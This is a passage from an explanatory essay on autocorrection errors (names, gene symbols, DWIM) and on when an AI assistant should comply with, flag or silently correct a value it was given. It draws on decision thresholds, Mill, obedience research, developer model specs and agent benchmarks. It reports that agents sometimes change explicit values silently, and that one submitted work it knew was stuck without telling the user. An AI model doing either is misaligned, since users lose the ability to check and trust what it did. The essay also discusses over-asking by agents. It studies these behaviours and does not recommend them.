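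The Irish Times' *Popular Irish names deemed typos by 'harmful' autocorrect filters* reports the campaign's finding that the dictionary marked 1,430 of 3,367 baby names from Northern Ireland in 2022 as typos. Many were Irish names such as Oisín and Méabh. The names were tested without accents because the official statistics leave them out, so some of the marked spellings may not have been the ones the parents chose.

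All these counts cover names that were underlined in red but left as the user typed them. Phone keyboards also change names. The Star's *'I Am Not A Typo'* (2024) gives examples from the campaign's members: autocorrect turned Dhruti into Dorito, Rashmi into Sashimi and Cathal into Cathedral. The recipient can't tell whether the mistake came from the software or from a careless sender. Rashmi Dyal-Chand, a Northeastern University professor who has studied the problem, told The Irish Times that she feels responsible when autocorrect changes the name of someone she is writing to, and that she emails them again to apologize.

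Marking a word as an error does less damage to a message than changing it, but it can still hurt the writer. Jayaraman (2024), a manager of Microsoft's Office products, wrote in *Microsoft's commitment to global inclusion in action* that labelling someone's name as a mistake can be "profoundly invalidating". Someone whose name is missing from the dictionary may see a red line whenever they sign a letter.

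In some programs, users can turn off automatic changes but keep the marks on possible errors. The University of Portsmouth explains how to do this in Microsoft Outlook, but notes that no single setting covers all of Microsoft's office apps.

After the I Am Not A Typo campaign had run for about a year, Microsoft added hundreds of names to the dictionary and improved the rules for recognizing likely names that aren't in it. Before the update, the campaign found that 43% of names from 2023 were marked as errors, according to MadeForMums. When it repeated the test on the latest names after the update, the figure was 2%, according to Creative Moment's *I Am Not A Typo campaign prompts Microsoft to update English (UK) dictionaries*.

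The improved rules matter because any list of words becomes outdated. Office Watch's *Slopaganda is Oxford's 2026 Word of the Year. Microsoft Word disagrees* (2026) found that Word still underlined "slopaganda" in red on 1 December 2026.

Careful typing also protects an unlisted name much less than a listed one. The keyboard that Fowler and colleagues tested considered only words in its vocabulary as corrections. Even if someone tapped the exact centre of every key in an unlisted name, the keyboard would replace it if a nearby listed word reached the threshold. The personalized version added a name to its vocabulary after the first use and could then weigh it against other words. This may partly explain why personalization cut false corrections so sharply.

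### Genes that became dates

A false correction in a spreadsheet can go unnoticed for years. Biologists used symbols such as SEPT2 and MARCH1 for certain genes. When someone enters SEPT2 in Microsoft Excel, the program converts it to a date, which it displays as 2-Sep and stores as a count of days since the start of 1900. A SEPT2 entered in 2016 was stored as 42615. Formatting the cell as text afterwards shows that number and doesn't restore the gene's name.

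Reading such an entry as a date may well be the best guess for Excel users as a whole. It makes little sense in a column that contains thousands of other gene symbols, but Excel's guess is based on the average user and doesn't take the rest of the column into account.

Ziemann and colleagues (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, scanned 35,175 Excel files that accompanied articles in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015. Of the 3,597 articles with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) contained altered gene names. The problem was more common in journals with a higher impact factor (a measure of how often a journal is cited), perhaps because their articles came with more and longer gene lists.

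Publicity did not solve the problem. Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, scanned articles from 2014 to 2020 and found errors in 3,436 of the 11,117 that had Excel gene lists, or 30.9%, with no decline after 2016. The difference between 19.6% in the earlier scan and 30.9% in this one doesn't prove that the problem grew, because the newer scan also detected genes that had turned into five-digit numbers such as 42615.

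Both figures count an article as affected if it contains even one altered name. A gene list can have tens of thousands of entries, so the share of names that Excel altered was much smaller. The errors were also hard to spot in such long lists, and *The importance of being the HGNC* notes that people working with them often didn't know Excel was making changes.

The HGNC, the committee that names human genes, eventually renamed 27 genes, so SEPT2 became SEPTIN2 and MARCH1 became MARCHF1. It changed the names because it had concluded that advising people to change their Excel settings would not work, as it explains on *Genenames.org*.

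But the old symbols stayed in use. *Gene Updater* describes a repair tool that its developers tested on files published in June 2022, after the renaming. Of the 81 files with gene symbols, 28 contained date errors, and the tool repaired 22 of them. The other six contained the dates 1 March or 2 March and nothing else to identify the gene. Excel had turned the symbols of two different genes, MARCH1 and MARC1, into 1 March, so nobody could recover the original from the date alone.

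In 2023, Microsoft added settings that let Excel users turn off such conversions, but left them on by default. The settings help people who already know about the problem, but the owners of those long gene lists often didn't know about it.

### Do What I Mean

Programmers had automatic correction decades before phones did. In the late 1960s, Warren Teitelman wrote DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", for a version of the programming language Lisp. When a program stopped at a name Lisp didn't recognize, DWIM looked for a similar name that Lisp did recognize. It asked the programmer before making a correction in cautious mode, but in trusting mode it made most corrections without asking and displayed what it had changed.

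DWIM normally made corrections only after the literal reading had failed. A misspelled function name would trigger it, but a valid number such as 5433 would not. This protects most deliberate deviations but misses any slip that happens to produce something valid.

A failed command isn't always a mistake, though. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, describes a user at the research centre Xerox PARC who typed `delete *$` to remove backup files, whose names ended in a dollar sign. There were no such files, so a DWIM feature that Teitelman had added to the system interpreted the command as `delete *` and began deleting everything on the disk. The user stopped it after losing about half a dozen files. The story is an anecdote and may be embellished, but in it the system clearly erred by changing a correct command when it should have deleted nothing.

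The glossary also reports complaints that Teitelman had written DWIM around his own typing mistakes and that it often mangled other people's. Some of them said the initials stood for "Damn Warren's Infernal Machine". Like the software's prior for baby names, DWIM's model of how people mistype suited some users better than others. That model is the other factor in the noisy-channel formula.

### From keyboards to assistants

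A keyboard corrects text in which slips are very common. In the simulation by Fowler and colleagues, more than a third of the words contained one. The general version of the keyboard repaired about 87% of those words and altered about 1.1% of the correct ones. If an assistant had the same rates with port numbers, where the earlier example assumed one slip in 1,000, it would make about 13 false corrections for every repair. An ideal corrector would intervene far less often where slips are rarer, but an assistant that has learned to fix everyday typos may not adjust.

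Keyboards and assistants also have different evidence about what the user meant. A phone keyboard receives the position of every tap, so it can distinguish a well-aimed letter from a doubtful one. An assistant receives only the finished characters, usually after the user has had a chance to reread them, but it can use the user's stated reasons, which a phone keyboard can't.

An assistant also has no obvious threshold to adjust. Fowler and colleagues could raise a single threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 and measure the result. When a language model writes 5432 because it recalled that number instead of copying the one it was given, no separate step compares the original value with its replacement and checks whether the change is probable enough. A developer could add such a step, but it could evaluate only the substitutions it detected.

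The most important difference between autocorrect and an AI assistant is where the change appears. Autocorrect's change shows up beside the cursor within a moment, and people still left 36% of the wrong corrections in place. An assistant may change a constant in a file the user never opens, and the user has little reason to check a value they have already stated.

The gene lists are a closer match for an assistant's wrong correction than the phone keyboard is, because a few wrong values were easy to miss among thousands of correct ones. But Excel converts the same gene names to dates every time, so researchers could write a program that searched for dates where gene names should be. A port number of 5432 in a configuration file looks normal, and only someone who knows that the user asked for 5433 could identify it as an error.

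## When should an assistant comply, flag or correct?

An assistant given port 5433 has to write some number, so it can't avoid the problem by doing nothing. In his 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research set out a general rule for weighing the probability of a mistake against the harm it would do.

Horvitz illustrated the rule with LookOut, a program that read a user's email and helped them add meetings to their calendar. A classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut waited, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

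Suppose the program can only wait or act, and *p* is the probability that the user wants the action. Compared with waiting, acting brings a benefit with probability *p* and does harm with probability 1 − *p*. It is worthwhile on average when *p* × benefit is greater than (1 − *p*) × harm, so *p* has to exceed

threshold = harm / (harm + benefit)

If an unwanted appointment wastes three times as much time as a wanted one saves, the program should act only when it is more than 75% sure.

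A needless question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but asking before a wanted action usually helps less than simply acting. The program should therefore wait when the user probably doesn't want the action, act when the user very likely does, and ask when the probability is in between. The two thresholds that separate these choices depend on the circumstances. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should be surer before it acts. A rushed user loses more when the program fails to help, so the program should act more readily.

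LookOut's users could set the costs and benefits, or the two thresholds, themselves. Horvitz did not report whether this saved them time. The rule is only arithmetic, so its usefulness in practice depends on how good the estimates are.

### The port decision in minutes

Let *q* be the probability that an unusual value is deliberate, which the noisy-channel formula estimates. The costs here are illustrative. A missed slip costs the user 20 minutes, spent finding out why the program connects to the wrong place. A silent false correction costs 60 minutes, because it is harder to trace. Reading a flag takes half a minute, and fixing a slip that the assistant has flagged takes one minute more. The average costs are then:

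- silent compliance: 20(1 − *q*)
- silent correction: 60*q*
- compliance with a flag: 0.5 + (1 − *q*)

Silent compliance is better than a flag when 19(1 − *q*) is less than 0.5, which means *q* is above about 97.4%. Silent correction is better than a flag when 61*q* is less than 1.5, which means *q* is below about 2.5%. Between those values, the assistant should use the port as written and flag it.

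Without the option to flag, the assistant should switch from correcting to complying when the probability that the choice is deliberate reaches 25%. Horvitz's formula gives the same result. A wrong correction wastes 60 minutes and a right one saves 20, so the assistant should correct only if the probability of a slip is above 60/80, or 75%. At that threshold, silently correcting or complying loses 15 minutes on average, and flagging loses 1.25.

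The next table applies these costs to the earlier estimates of *q*, in minutes.

| Value and evidence | *q* | Comply silently | Correct silently | Comply and flag |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5442, nothing else known | 10% | 18.0 | 6.0 | 1.4 |
| 5442, if most people leave out the default | 53% | 9.5 | 31.6 | 1.0 |
| 5433, nothing else known | 97.1% | 0.58 | 58.3 | 0.53 |
| 5433, if most people leave out the default | 99.7% | 0.06 | 59.8 | 0.50 |
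| 5442, with a stated reason | 99.8% | 0.04 | 59.9 | 0.50 |

The first estimate for 5433 is just inside the range for a flag. Of the 100,000 requests in the original example, 3,090 contained 5433. Those users would lose 1,800 minutes in total if the assistant silently complied and 1,635 if it flagged the number, so the choice between the two hardly matters. They would lose 180,000 minutes if it silently corrected the number. If most people leave out the default, the assistant should just use a typed 5433.

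Other costs move the thresholds. If a missed slip costs *M* minutes, a silent false correction *C*, reading a flag *r* and fixing a flagged slip *f*, then

comply silently when *q* > 1 − *r* / (*M* − *f*)

correct silently when *q* < (*r* + *f*) / (*C* + *f*)

Someone deep in other work might lose two minutes to each flag instead of half a minute. The first threshold then drops from 97.4% to 89.5%, and the assistant should no longer flag 5433. If flags take half a minute but a missed slip wastes 200 minutes instead of 20, the threshold rises to about 99.7%.

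An assistant's estimate of *q* may be badly wrong, which is a reason to flag. Flagging loses an average of 0.5 to 1.5 minutes whatever the true value of *q*, whereas silent compliance can lose up to 20 minutes and silent correction up to 60. Suppose an assistant puts *q* at 1% when the true figure is 50%. Silent correction appears to lose the least time, at 0.6 minutes, but actually loses 30, compared with one minute for a flag.

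The rule also can't fix a prior that excludes the right answer. If the model assigns zero probability to a new name, *q* is zero, so an assistant following the rule would silently correct the name.

### Correcting openly or asking first

The assistant could also write 5432 and tell the user about the change. If restoring the original takes one minute, the expected loss is 0.5 + *q* minutes. This is better than complying with a flag whenever the value is more likely to be a slip than a choice. It is also better than silent correction unless *q* is below about 0.8%, which removes most of the case for correcting silently.

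A third option is to ask before writing anything. If the user needs half a minute to read the question and half a minute to answer it, asking takes one minute of their time and prevents both errors. With these figures, asking never takes less time than the quicker of the two open responses, which takes at most one minute.

However, this comparison assumes that people read every notice, and the autocorrect experiments suggest that they won't. Suppose that users overlook one notice in ten and then lose all the time that the mistake wastes, while the average reading time stays the same. Users now lose an average of 0.5 + 2.9(1 − *q*) minutes if the assistant complies and flags, and 0.5 + 6.9*q* minutes if it corrects and leaves a notice. Asking still takes one minute, because the work waits for the answer. The table gives the range of *q* in which each response takes the least time.

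| Response | If users read every notice | If they overlook one in ten |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct silently | below 0.8% | below 0.9% |
| Correct and say so | 0.8% to 50% | 0.9% to 7% |
| Ask first | never cheapest | 7% to 83% |
| Comply and flag | 50% to 97.4% | 83% to 97.1% |
| Comply silently | above 97.4% | above 97.1% |

Even a small failure rate makes asking the best response to most doubtful values. The thresholds for the silent responses hardly change. The range in which open correction is best shrinks the most, because an overlooked correction of a deliberate value wastes 60 minutes, while an overlooked slip wastes only 20.

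The one-minute question also works only if somebody is there to answer it. A coding agent that stops at midnight to ask about a port may waste the whole night. It could instead write the code with the port as given, put the value in one place where it's easy to change, and mention the port at the top of its report.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Flagging a problem afterwards helps only if the user can still fix it. An earlier edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI wanted the assistant to work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask when appropriate.

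In the port example, suppose the user asks the assistant to delete the database on port 5433, and a different database runs on 5432. Deleting the wrong database, whichever it is, would lose the user 100 hours, or 6,000 minutes. Flagging the port after the deletion would save none of that time. Asking first takes one minute, so it is better than going ahead unless the chance of error is below 1 in 6,000. An assistant that is 99.7% sure the user meant 5433 would lose the user about 18 minutes on average by going ahead, so it should ask. If it were equally sure about the port in ordinary connection code, it should write the code without comment.

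If the user is away and waiting for an answer would delay the work by an hour, asking is no longer the obvious choice at 99.7%, since the expected loss from going ahead is only 18 minutes. The assistant often has a third option, such as backing up the database before deleting it. If the backup takes five minutes to make and half an hour to restore, this adds a little over five minutes on average, much less than the time lost by waiting or the expected loss from going ahead without a backup.

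Horvitz similarly recommended doing less under uncertainty but doing it correctly, so that the user has little to undo. When LookOut couldn't determine which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. An assistant can likewise prepare a command without running it, or run it on a copy.

A mistyped dose can injure a patient who never saw the request, and no amount of time saved makes up for that. The assistant should question a dose, or any similar value, that is likely to be dangerous if wrong, even when the person who wrote it is probably right. Someone who meant the dose can confirm it quickly.

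### The argument for deference

Users know things that an assistant doesn't. The person who types port 5433 may be following a network administrator's rule or avoiding an old program that uses 5432.

That argument is weaker than it looks if *q* is accurate, because a good estimate already counts the people who have reasons the assistant can't see. The argument is strong when the assistant underestimates how many such people there are. Training text probably encourages this mistake, since private configurations rarely appear in it. To correct for this, an assistant should raise its estimate of *q* for explicit values.

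Another argument for deference, which doesn't depend on probability, is that some choices belong to the user even when they are bad. John Stuart Mill discussed a similar problem in the fifth chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), where someone is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn them, Mill thought a bystander could seize them and turn them back without really infringing their liberty, because they do not want to fall into the river. But when harm is possible but not certain, he thought only the person crossing can judge whether the risk is worth taking, so others should warn them and let them go on. Mill made exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too agitated or absorbed to think clearly.

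An assistant can warn a user by flagging the apparent mistake. Mill allows stopping someone without a warning when harm is certain and there is no time to warn them, but an assistant seldom faces either condition. It is already writing a reply, so it can add a sentence of warning. For the user who wanted a hard-coded API key, the fitting response was to keep the key and recommend moving it out of the code.

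The comparison is less clear for slips. Someone who types 5433 by accident has not decided to take a risk, and changing the number to 5432 gives them what they wanted. In this respect they resemble the person who doesn't know the bridge is unsafe. Mill's example therefore supports correcting a slip when the assistant is certain it is one and cannot reach the user, but not overruling a choice the assistant considers unwise.

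Another reason not to change a port silently is that the user can't object until the program fails, whereas a person whom a bystander pulls back from a bridge knows it has happened and can argue. Mill was also writing about risks that people take for themselves, so the user's right to take risks doesn't settle what the assistant should do if the wrong port would overwrite a colleague's data.

### The argument for correction

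In some settings, most things that look like mistakes are mistakes, as most requests for port 5442 were in the earlier example. An assistant that defers to the user in these settings will mostly leave mistakes in place.

Silent correction can be the right response. When writers ask an assistant to polish an essay that contains "teh", perhaps one in 1,000 wants to keep it. That puts *q* at 0.1%, below the threshold for silent correction even if a false correction wastes an hour, and in an essay it will usually waste much less. Silent correction is no longer right if the essay is about typing errors, because a deliberate "teh" is then far more likely.

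Literal obedience can also defeat the purpose of a request. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) contrast two people who try to take control of a self-driving car. The car should hand control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who switches on manual driving by accident. Both give the same command, so the car can tell the two cases apart only by inferring what each person wants.

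### When inference beats obedience

Milli and colleagues modeled this mathematically. A person repeatedly orders a robot to take one of several actions. Each action's value depends on its *features*, the things about it that matter to the person, and on how much weight the person gives each feature. The robot can see the features in its model but has to infer the weights from the orders.

The person tends to order the better action but sometimes makes mistakes. The probability of each order follows

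P(order *a*) ∝ e^(value of *a* / β)

where a larger β means more mistakes. With two actions, one worth 4 points more than the other, and a β of 2, the person orders the better one about 88% of the time.

An obedient robot follows every order, including mistaken ones. A robot can instead estimate the person's preferences from all the orders so far and take the action that looks best. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot that does this ideally, with a correct model of the person, does at least as well on average as the obedient one in every round. The two do equally well only if the ideal robot always obeys, which happens only when the person never makes mistakes. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by inferring their preferences, but the more slowly it learns, because each order is less informative.

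The gain depends on the robot having the right model. In simulations with ten actions, a robot whose model lacked some features that mattered to the person disobeyed more often than it should have, and could leave the person worse off than blind obedience would. When the model instead included extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more often than it would have with the correct model, but still did better than a blindly obedient one.

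Every request for port 5433 looks like a mistake if the assistant's model of the task includes the standard port but not the possibility of a second cluster. Once the model includes that possibility, the same requests make sense. So an assistant that isn't sure what matters to the user should consider more possible reasons for an odd value, even if some turn out to be irrelevant.

A robot will never carry out an order if no weights in its model would make the ordered action the best one, whatever the person's reasons are. An assistant makes the same mistake when it gives a new model name zero probability.

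Milli and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which picks the weights that make the person's orders most probable and ignores prior expectations about the weights. With a limit on the size of the weights, a robot using this method obeys the first order whenever some possible set of weights would justify it. A reader interpreting a port number can do the same by dropping the prior from the noisy-channel formula. The intended value that makes a written 5433 most probable is 5433 itself, so this reader always takes the number literally. A wrong estimate of how often the person makes mistakes affected the ideal method but not the simpler one.

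The simple robot should nearly always agree with a first order, so frequent disagreement suggests that its model is missing something. The researchers built a robot that used this as a warning sign. It obeyed the first ten orders while checking whether it would have followed each one based on its model alone, and it kept obeying if it would often have disobeyed. This robot did better than one without the check when the model was missing features, and just as well when it wasn't.

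If a project has several unusual settings that fit together, the assistant may have misunderstood the project, rather than found a careless author's mistakes. In that case, it should change less.

The robot in the model sees many orders from one person with stable preferences, while an assistant in a new conversation may see only one order. Unlike an assistant, the robot also can't ask a question or explain what it did. The proof therefore supports inferring what people want, but not changing their values without telling them. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models of people are better.

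### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Two leading developers have published documents that deal with this choice. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published on 21 January 2026, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models and is used in their training. OpenAI published the current edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it explained that models need to use good judgement where specific instructions run out, while staying faithful to what people intend.

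Anthropic and OpenAI both reject purely literal obedience. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so a single word could be too literal. Substantive edits would be too liberal for someone who asks for help with an essay's flow, since they probably don't want new content. OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, warns that a model which follows instructions only literally will fail in cases people did not anticipate. It also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because this replaces the person's judgement with the model's own.

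Anthropic and OpenAI take positions on autonomy that are close to Mill's. Under Anthropic's guidance, Claude can voice concerns about how a user wants a bug fixed, but should try to fix it the user's way. Businesses that build products on Claude can make reasonable product decisions without justifying them. OpenAI uses the example of an angry email that the sender might later regret. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

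This covers overruled choices well. A model that replaces a working but unusual code pattern because it prefers the common one would go against both documents. Slips are harder to cover, because a mistyped port isn't a decision the assistant could respect.

In Anthropic's closest example, Claude is fixing one bug in someone else's code and notices others. It should point them out but not necessarily fix them, since the user probably wants the whole program to work. For an odd port number, this favours complying but flagging the port. But an odd port may not be a bug, and Anthropic also warns that needless caution has real drawbacks, so the example doesn't show how suspicious a value must look before Claude should mention it.

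*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by Mowshowitz, lists an early 2025 guideline headed "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", which was a default that context could override. Under the October 2026 edition of the spec, according to Mowshowitz, a model that faces an ambiguous request should cover the different readings if it can, check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection, and seek clarification or offer safer alternatives as needed. For a port number, covering both readings could mean making the number easy to change. Writing code that connects to both databases would be worse than choosing either one.

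Anthropic asks Claude to identify the most plausible interpretation, to avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. These instructions can conflict. If only 10% of the people who write 5442 mean it, the most plausible interpretation is that the user wanted 5432, but making that change means assuming that the number the user wrote is wrong. The most plausible interpretation is also not always the best one to act on. When *q* is 40%, a slip is more likely than a choice, yet silent correction would waste 24 minutes on average and silent compliance only 12.

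OpenAI's new edition has a section on memories and earlier conversations, which matters here because a user's history changes *q*. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the model should use such context without letting it override the details of the request. So if a user asked for 5432 in ten earlier projects and now asks for 5433, the model should use 5433. The history might still justify a flag, since it makes a slip more likely.

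Neither company's guidance on interpreting requests sets a probability at which a value counts as ambiguous, or specifies whether missing a mistake is worse than "correcting" a deliberate choice. Mowshowitz criticizes many of OpenAI's new examples because their answers are too obvious to help with hard cases. The angry email is an easy case because everyone can see what the sender may regret. With an unusual port, the model has much less evidence about whether the value is a mistake.

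Agents that work alone may have nobody to answer their questions. Anthropic notes that businesses sometimes run Claude in automated systems with no human user in the conversation, and it expects to publish more detailed guidance for agents. OpenAI had a principle that models should control and communicate the side effects of their actions, which plausibly covers changing a setting without being asked. Mowshowitz reports that the October update moved this principle to a level where users can explicitly override it.

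The documents describe intentions, and the models may behave differently. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution. OpenAI similarly admits that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic could each add a narrow rule against replacing an explicit value without telling the user. OpenAI's updated Model Spec already asks models to be truthful about what they do, which is consistent with such a rule, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Anthropic generally prefers judgement to fixed rules, which can work badly in unforeseen situations, but it accepts that rules make behaviour more predictable and easier to test. A rule about explicit values would be unusually easy to test,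 because a program could compare the numbers and names in the request with those in the result.

With the port costs, such a rule would waste at most half a minute per value, and only where a slip is almost certain. If an essay had 100 typing errors, a separate report of each one would be tiresome. The assistant could instead say in one sentence that it had corrected the spelling, and separately mention any name, number or quotation it had changed.

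## What makes a flag useful, and when do people ignore it?

Reading a flag about a single port number takes only half a minute, but a large project can contain hundreds of unusual values. Suppose it has 200, of which 4 are slips. An assistant that flags all 200 raises 196 false alarms, or 49 for each slip it finds. Using the times from the port example, the user spends 100 minutes reading flags and 4 minutes fixing slips, while the slips would have wasted 80 minutes if the assistant had said nothing.

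That comparison also assumes that the user reads all 200 flags. Suppose they read 20, find almost nothing wrong and dismiss the rest. If the slips are scattered at random, the user catches 0.4 slips on average and loses about 82 minutes, slightly more than with no flags at all. If the assistant could flag only the 20 most suspicious values, and these included 3 of the 4 slips, the loss would fall to 33 minutes, with fewer than six false alarms per slip caught.

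### Alert fatigue in hospitals

Doctors face this problem with prescribing software, which in many hospitals warns them about allergies, doses and drugs that interact badly. They can *override* a warning by prescribing the drug anyway. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed 17 papers in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. The main exception was serious overdose alerts, of which they overrode about a quarter. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) found almost the same range, 46% to 96%, across 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. In a newer hospital study, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts.

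The usual explanation is *alert fatigue*, which van der Sijs and colleagues describe as a mental state in which too many alerts have used up a person's time and energy, so they may ignore important alerts along with trivial ones. In the 200-value project, someone who dismisses every flag unread is right 98% of the time, so the habit is easy to form and hard to break. In one study in the 2006 review, overrides rose from about 50% to 75% over five years.

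Doctors who override most alerts may still be reading them. They may know that a patient has taken the same drugs safely before, or plan to monitor the patient closely. Across the studies Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate. In three studies in the 2006 review, patients suffered harm after only 2% to 6% of overridden alerts.

Some doctors do ignore alerts, though. The 2006 review cites a study in which 22% of general practitioners admitted to overriding drug interaction alerts without checking them. In another study, on doses for patients with kidney disease, doctors overrode 48% of the correct alerts.

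It is less certain that the number of alerts causes this. Van der Sijs and colleagues could not find a relationship between alert volume and override rates, perhaps because they had few studies to compare. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them than nurses who got fewer than 10. That study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and compared different nurses at one point in time.

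*Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* cites research in which acceptance fell by about 30% with each further alert during a patient's visit. If that decline compounds, clinicians would accept the sixth alert about a sixth as often as the first.

### The Mizuho order

On 8 December 2005, the Japanese brokerage Mizuho Securities received a client's order to sell one share of J-Com, a recruitment firm, for 610,000 yen. An employee entered an order to sell 610,000 shares at 1 yen each. The Yomiuri Shimbun (2005) reported that the employee had mixed up the price and the number of shares, and that Mizuho had ignored warnings from its computer system. Mizuho's president told reporters that "someone unintentionally ignored the alerts", according to domain-b (2005), an Indian business news site.

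*610,000 Shares Each for 1 Yen at TSE* (2005), a blog post from two days after the trade, states that the employee ignored the warning because such warnings were very common in daily trading. A personal blog is a weak source, but the explanation fits how doctors respond to alerts.

The order should have stood out even among routine warnings. It offered 610,000 shares, more than 41 times as many as J-Com had issued, according to The Japan Times' *Mizuho Securities mars J-Com's market debut* (2005). Nobody could have delivered that many, so the order was almost certainly a mistake, and the software could have refused it outright. Some hospitals use a similar "hard stop" for dangerous prescriptions, and Poly and colleagues think this can reduce inappropriate overrides if hospitals use it sparingly.

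Wright's Euromoney article *Japan* describes how the employee noticed the mistake within minutes and tried to cancel the order. The cancellation failed, and three days later the Tokyo Stock Exchange admitted that a malfunction in its own system had blocked it (Reuters, 2005). Mizuho tried to buy the shares back, and domain-b put its loss at around 27 billion yen ($224 million). An assistant that relies on the user to undo a mistake takes the same risk, because the undo may fail even if the user notices the mistake quickly.

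### Asking, noting and undoing

An assistant can ask before acting, comply and add a note, or correct the value and offer an undo. Some familiar programs already work in similar ways.

Git, a program that developers use to record changes to their code, lets users choose among several of these designs. Its `help.autocorrect` setting controls what happens when someone mistypes a command, such as `git comit` instead of `git commit`. The table summarizes the options in Git's documentation.

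| Setting | What Git does | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| `0` (the default) | Suggests `commit` but runs nothing | Retyping the command |
| `prompt` | Asks whether to run `commit` | Answering yes or no |
| `20` | Runs `commit` after two seconds | Stopping it in time if the guess is wrong |
| `immediate` | Runs `commit` at once | Undoing it if the guess is wrong |
| `never` | Neither suggests nor runs anything | Finding the mistake alone |

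Scott Chacon, writing on the blog of the software company GitButler, thinks most people would find `prompt` the most reasonable setting. The delay is harder to use well because users need enough time to read the message and cancel the command. Git counts the delay in tenths of a second, so a user who entered 1, perhaps expecting it to mean "on", once had a tenth of a second to stop the command. The patch *help* made 1 mean "immediate", and in the mailing-list discussion of it, a developer called the choice of unit a mistake.

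In its development code, Git switches the autocorrect setting from `prompt` to `never` when nobody is at the terminal to answer, so it doesn't guess at a correction for a mistyped command.

Like DWIM, Git looks for a correction only if the command doesn't exist, and it applies one only if exactly one valid command is similar. Its decision is therefore easier than an assistant's about an unusual but valid port.

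Search engines often correct first and offer an undo. When Google has high confidence that a query is misspelled, it searches for the corrected words and puts "Showing results for" above the results, with a link to search for the original words. When its confidence is lower, it keeps the original query and displays "Did you mean" above the results. The user can undo a wrong correction with one click, because the search hasn't changed anything and the notice is on the page they are already reading. The WiseType keyboard similarly let users restore the original spelling with one tap.

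This design suits code less well. By the time the user notices a changed port, the program may have written data to the wrong database, and moving that data back could take much longer than the few seconds needed to restore the port number.

### When questions help coding agents

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether coding agents do better when they ask the user questions. The researchers had a language model shorten 500 descriptions of real software problems, removing details such as code samples and error messages. Another model played the user and answered questions from the full description. Agents solved up to 74% more problems when they were required to ask questions than when they worked from the shortened descriptions alone. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest to its success rate with the full descriptions, reaching 89% of it.

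The best questions were about things only the user knew. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first, then asked about four questions per problem. Qwen 3 Coder asked about six, including some it could have answered by reading the code. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about technical details that a user might not know.

The agents were much worse at deciding whether to ask. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave them a mixture of full and shortened descriptions, and varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions. In the table, "needless" is the percentage of full descriptions that prompted a question, and "missed" is the percentage of shortened descriptions that did not.

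| Model | Needless, neutral instruction | Missed, neutral instruction | Needless, strong encouragement | Missed, strong encouragement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 | 44 | 3 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 81 | 36 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30 | 31 | 4 | 94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46 | 57 | 93 | 6 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Strong encouragement to ask questions helped Claude Sonnet 4 on both measures, but it made Llama ask about almost everything, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked. An instruction to "ask if anything is unclear" can therefore cause many false alarms in one model and have no effect on another.

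Newer models also struggle when the gaps appear only after work has begun. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks when it had all the information, but 39% when it had to ask for what was missing. It asked about 61% of the gaps, and 54% of its questions were relevant. On the software tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex dropped from 67% to 2%.

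Models didn't always ask a question when they noticed a problem. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed under "alignment", Claude recognized in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway, when it could at least have told the user. Training improved this kind of judgement in a smaller model, which learned to ask more relevant questions and find more of the gaps. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa.

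In *CONTRA*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a way to filter out pointless questions. Their system generates two plausible answers to each question, writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if the two groups of programs reliably behave differently. It also drops questions that the user's request already answers.

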